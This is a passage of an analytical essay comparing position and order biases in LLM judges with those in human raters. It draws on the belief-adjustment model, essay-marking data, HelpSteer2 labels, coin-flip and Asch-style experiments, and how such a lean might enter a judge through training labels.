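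Tasting gives mixed results as well. Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who tasted a few glasses of the same wine in a row tended to prefer the first. In longer sequences, tasters who knew a lot about wine tended to prefer the last ones.

People have no single order effect that a model could copy. Whether they favor early or late items depends on the length of the list, how they receive it, and how much effort they make.

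### When people judge step by step and when they judge at the end

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring such results under one rule in 1992, with what they called the belief-adjustment model. A person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and revises it as evidence arrives. In a simplified form, evidence of strength s changes the belief as follows:

evidence in favor: new belief = S + (1 − S) × s

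evidence against: new belief = S − S × s

Unfavorable evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and favorable evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Suppose the belief S starts at 0.5 and two pieces of evidence, one for and one against, each have strength 0.4. If the favorable piece comes first, S rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If it comes second, S falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both cases S ends up on the side of the later piece, which is a recency effect.

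This applies to people who state or update their belief after each piece of evidence. People who give one judgment at the end tend to anchor on the early evidence and adjust too little for the rest. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore predicted primacy when the evidence is short and simple. They predicted recency again when the evidence is complex, because people work through it one piece at a time even if they give a judgment only at the end.

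The model covers evidence about a single claim, but it can also describe a comparison if the claim is "the first answer is better". A good first answer then supports the claim, and a good second answer counts against it. A step-by-step reader of two equally good answers ends at 0.42 and leans toward the second. If both answers are equally bad, the evidence against the claim comes first, so the reader ends at 0.58 and leans toward the first answer.

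If the reader anchors on the first answer and makes only half of the second adjustment, two good answers lead to 0.56, which favors the first, and two bad ones lead to 0.44, which favors the second. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in language models with pairs of colors and résumés. In pairs, at least, their models resembled people who judge at the end.

The resemblance ends there. Anchoring on the first item gives each position a fixed weight, but no set of fixed weights could explain the choices among three colors. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear how position biases in models differ from those in people. To tell whether a model shares a human mechanism, an experimenter has to vary something that changes the human effect and check whether the model's effect changes in the same way.

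In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the timing of a question affects many language models as it affects people. People's primacy or recency depends on whether they update their beliefs as the evidence arrives or only at the end. They found that timing produced opposite biases in models and people, and that the models' biases were larger in newer models than in their predecessors. The study examined how evidence changes a judgment, which is not quite the same as choosing between two answers. Still, if models had learned their order effects from people, the timing of the question should shift both in the same direction.

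### How far human raters lean between two texts

The largest set of human comparisons comes from No More Marking, a company that organizes the marking of school essays by comparative judgment, in which teachers see two essays side by side and choose the better one. Of 37,264,475 decisions in its database, 19,003,267 (51%) went to the essay on the left. With so many decisions, chance cannot explain the extra percentage point, but for two equally good essays it corresponds to a b of only about 0.04 in the formula for a pairwise judge.

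The company also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeat 398 of these comparisons on 48 stories by ten-year-olds. The model listed technical features of each story, with quotations, before choosing one. At a temperature of zero, 23% of its decisions changed when the stories swapped places, and it leaned toward the second story. No More Marking concluded that human judges are not biased to a similar degree.

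That comparison mixes two measures, since 23% is a flip rate and 51% is a first-pick rate. Even if the model had picked the second story in both orders for every flipped pair, its first-pick rate would have been 38.5%. It therefore leaned toward one position by at most 11.5 percentage points, compared with one point for the teachers. The teachers' flip rate is unknown, because measuring it would require the same teacher to judge the same pair twice. An undecided person can also flip, so Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, used random choice as their baseline. Random choice picks the first answer in both orders a quarter of the time and the second in both orders another quarter.

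An average over many teachers can also hide strong individual biases. If half of them chose the left essay 70% of the time and the other half 32% of the time, the average would still be 51%. A single language model's bias isn't averaged out in this way, so the fair comparison would be with individual raters.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares people's and models' choices on the same pairs of answers, shown in random order. As a group, the people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. All three model judges favored the second answer by a statistically significant margin, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges agreed with people on about 70% of the pairs and with one another on about 80%.

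One set of human labels does lean noticeably toward Response 2. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) hired raters through Scale AI to compare two answers to each prompt. Three to five people judged each pair, first scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then saying which they preferred and how strongly. Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference. Response 1 won 47% of the pairs that had a winner.

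The researchers offer two explanations. The raters may have been swayed by the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the answers labeled Response 2. The helpfulness scores show nearly the same gap, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of the pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. Better answers in second place would produce that gap, but so could a habit of favoring the second answer, because the raters gave the scores with both answers in front of them.

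Showing each pair in both orders would have separated the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their version of the formula, in which the position term is a quarter of the difference between an answer's log odds of winning when it comes first and when it comes second.

They also show what happens when raters may not call a tie, as in HelpSteer2. Let π_A be the share of pairs in which a rater truly prefers the first answer, π_T the share in which the rater has no preference, and a the probability that such a tie goes to the first. The first answer then wins with probability

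π_A + a × π_T

Suppose raters prefer the first answer on 40% of pairs, prefer the second on 40%, and are undecided on 20%. If they choose the first answer in only 40% of the ties, it wins 48% of the time. A clear habit in breaking ties thus moves the first answer's win rate only two points from 50%. The HelpSteer2 data look somewhat like this, since 3.7 of the 5.1 points between the two responses come from pairs where one was only "slightly better". But a small difference in quality would also show up in those pairs.

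### People and models on the same tasks

Raters who compare two answers read both, but people who choose from a long list often don't read it all, and their position bias is then much larger than the models'. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 language models each play 1,440 listeners with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Each simulated listener saw 48 song titles in random order and picked four whose lyrics it wanted to read.

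Most of the models spread their choices almost evenly over the 48 places in the list, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early places. The researchers compared this with data from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs from a website, and found that people favored early places far more than the models did. They suggest that people lack the capacity to go through all 48 songs, which resembles Krosnick and Alwin's account of surveys. A transformer processes every title, so it has no such reason to stop early.

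The people in Music Lab listened to recordings and sampled as many songs as they liked, while the models read titles and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. Even so, the difference in results is hard to reconcile with the idea that models absorb all human order effects, because this effect is one of the largest in humans and most of the models did not show it.

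Even when models copy a human habit, they may not copy its sensitivity to order. When people invent a series of coin flips, they usually start with heads. In an earlier study, 87% did so when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% when they mentioned tails first. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, ran the same comparison on six models at a temperature of 1.5.

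| Who made up the flips | Started with heads, heads mentioned first | Started with heads, tails mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 91% |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly followed the human pattern. Four models did the opposite, starting with heads more often when the prompt mentioned it last. The temperature was very high, which makes a model's output erratic, so the smaller differences may mean little.

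When simply asked to flip a coin, however, most of the models named heads even more often than people do, and Llama 3 named it in all 660 trials at temperatures up to 1. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspect the cause is the phrase "heads or tails", which the models must have seen many times. This is plausible evidence that models can pick up a preference for a word from human text, but they did not pick up the effect of mentioning one word before the other.

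Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment. He wrote 200 pairs of candidate descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair used the same three favorable and three unfavorable adjectives, but one began with the favorable ones. When asked which candidate to interview, GPT-4o chose the one with the favorable words first in 65.5% of the pairs and the other in 31%, which agrees with Asch's primacy effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each kind equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose every time because the candidates were the same.

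When Hämäläinen had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the pattern changed.

| Higher rating went to | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable words first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Favorable words last | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Neither | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

All three models now leaned toward the candidate whose favorable words came last. This setup is closer to Asch's, since each of his groups also judged one description, but the result was the reverse of his. Hämäläinen suggests that a model trained to predict the next word may give nearby words more weight. GPT-4o can favor early text in a comparison and late text in a rating, so its order effect depends on the form of the question.

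*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares how people and models make repeated choices while seeing the results. Both showed recency effects, but the models mostly followed the latest outcome and almost ignored earlier ones, while people drew on a longer stretch of experience. People's reactions to a rare event also rose and fell over the following rounds instead of simply fading.

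In some tasks the models' order effects are larger than people's. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments that other researchers had run on people in 2019. In the first, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants learn that one of the two has performed surgery and estimate the chance that this person is the doctor. They also estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and half answer that question first.

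Vitali and Banaji found that the order of the questions changed the estimates of 294 people, but changed those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more. They measured the change with a correlation that is 0 when the answers from the two orders overlap completely and 1 when every answer from one order exceeds every answer from the other. The correlation was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a second experiment, with a pilot and a flight attendant, order affected both models but had no effect on 348 people.

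These results are weaker evidence about position bias than they appear. In at least 99% of the hospital sessions, the models stated that no nurse performs surgery, which implies that the surgeon must be the doctor. After saying so, Claude put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 cases. When the question about nurses came last, its median estimate was 95%. The correlation is high mainly because the model's answers hardly vary, so even a five-point shift separates the two groups. The experiment also changed the order of the questions rather than the order of the options. In a pilot study closer to a judge's task, the models' ratings of another person's statement changed with whether the man or the woman came first in the story, while people's ratings did not.

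People show a stronger order effect than models in the song list, a weaker one in Vitali and Banaji's second experiment, and one in a different direction for most of the coin flips. The human data mostly come from older studies with slightly different procedures, and most of the models date from 2023 to 2025. But if models simply reproduced human order effects, the differences between people and models should be more consistent across tasks.

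### How a human lean could enter a judge

A judge could pick up human order effects from the text it first learns from. People who write comparisons, exam questions and arguments may tend to put the better option in one place, and a model that learned this pattern would apply it to a pair of answers. Since companies train on much of the same public text, their models should then lean the same way, even before they are trained to be assistants. The coin flips illustrate how text might produce such a habit, but also that models pick it up unevenly. Llama 3 began 97% of its series of flips with heads, tails, heads, heads, but Llama 3.1, which splits text into tokens in the same way, did not.

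The other route runs through preference labels. Whether a lean in the labels can reach a model depends on how the developer uses them. Many developers train a reward model, which reads one answer y to a prompt x and gives it a score r. HelpSteer2's basic version learns from each pair by minimizing

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

This formula does not include an answer's position on the rater's screen. If raters favored the second answer, some pairs would be mislabeled, but the reward model could not learn to prefer second answers because it is not given their order. Direct preference optimization also treats the two answers separately. The raters' bias would matter only if the answers shown second differed from the others in some way the model could detect.

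A developer can also train a model to read both answers and name the better one, in which case the input includes their order. If Response 2 wins more often in the training data, guessing "Response 2" is right more often than not, and training can teach the model to favor it. This is true whether raters picked the second answer out of habit or the second answers were really better. Xinyi Wu and colleagues' small networks learned to favor whichever position their training data favored, so a transformer can almost certainly learn this kind of preference.

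Researchers who run human evaluations routinely randomize the order of the answers. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), for example, 100 annotators compared an AI answer with one written by a real user, and the order varied from item to item. Randomizing keeps position bias from favoring either source, but it does not by itself remove the bias from a training set. If raters choose the second answer 53% of the time and the developer stores the answers in the order the raters saw them, Response 2 still wins 53% of the time in the training data. The developer has to shuffle each pair again before training or include it in both orders.

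After such a shuffle, the raters' position bias can only add noise to the labels, and it adds very little. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the overall figures from HelpSteer2 imply that sensitivity to quality falls by only about 0.4%.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues came close to testing the label route. One of their models, based on Llama-3.1-70B, read both responses, wrote a justification and named the better one. They trained the full version on every pair plus a copy with the responses swapped and the label changed to match, and trained another version without the copies.

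| Training data | All of RewardBench | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exchanged copies | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Without them | 86.8% | 95.8% | 76.1% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

The copies raised accuracy most on Chat-Hard and slightly lowered it on Chat and Reasoning. But a judge can be equally accurate with or without a lean, and the copies also double the number of training examples, which may help on its own. To test inheritance, the researchers would have needed to compare how often the judges trained with and without the copies pick the first response. A stronger test would add a third version, trained on the same labels with Response 1 and Response 2 exchanged throughout. If the lean came from the labels, the original version should lean toward the second response, the version with copies should have almost no lean, and the exchanged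 version should lean toward the first.

### Sizes and directions that people do not supply

The difference in size between human and judge position bias is a problem for the idea that judges inherit the bias from human labels. In the three sets of human comparisons, the first answer wins between 47% and 51% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second news summary in both orders on 79% of the pairs. A judge trained to imitate raters with a three-point lean would not do this unless training greatly magnified the lean.

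Part of the magnification could come from how a judge reports its verdict. At a temperature of zero, a judge that gives the second answer a probability of 53% picks it every time. But this affects only pairs that the judge finds nearly equal. If g is 1 and b is −0.13, the value implied by HelpSteer2's totals if the pairs were equal in quality, position would decide only pairs with a quality gap below 0.13. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order on 91% of pairs that had not been chosen for being close.

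The direction of the bias differs between models, which is a problem for both routes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports swap tests in which three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position both times on 18% of the pairs, and favored the first on 94% of those. PaLM 2 S did so on 21% of the pairs, and favored the second on 91% of those. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so on 56% of the pairs, and favored the second on 99% of those.

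| Who judged | Texts | First-pick rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (No More Marking) | School essays | 51% |
| Raters (*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*) | Answers to prompts | About 50% |
| Raters (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues) | Answers to prompts | 47%, perhaps because the second answers were better |
| PaLM 2 L (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | Summaries | 58% |
| PaLM 2 S (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | Summaries | 41% |
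| PaLM 2 XS (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | Summaries | 23% |

Models of one family presumably learn from similar text, so a regularity in that text should bias all three in the same direction. Their disagreement does not refute the idea that all judges copy one human preference, because training differs between sizes and a small model may learn a crude habit that a larger one overrides. But it fits the idea poorly, as does the rest of the record. In 2026 the average model picked the first of two short stories 63% of the time in @LechMazur's benchmark, while all three judges of news summaries leaned toward the second.

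Different companies hire different raters, and human choices lean slightly left in one dataset and slightly toward the second answer in another. This could explain a small difference between two companies' judges. It could not explain why one model's position preference reverses between good and bad résumés, or why Claude-v1's reversed when the assistants' names changed, because a position bias in the labels would push a model the same way in each case.

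The human explanation works only if raters reverse as well, favoring the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones. The belief-adjustment model predicts this reversal for people who judge only after reading both answers. HelpSteer2 could give a first indication, because its raters scored every answer separately. If their preference for Response 2 were strongest among pairs with low scores and became a preference for Response 1 among pairs with high scores, raters and models would share a pattern that does not show in the overall totals.

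Judges could also inherit position bias from other models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* measured this bias in PaLM 2 because it used these models in place of human raters to label preferences. If PaLM 2 XS labeled each pair in only one order, its labels would favor the second summary far more strongly than any of the human sets does. A judge trained on such labels without shuffling could acquire a large bias whose direction depends on the labeling model. Inheritance from models fits the sizes and mixed directions of judges' biases better than inheritance from people does, but it doesn't explain how the labeling model acquired its own bias.
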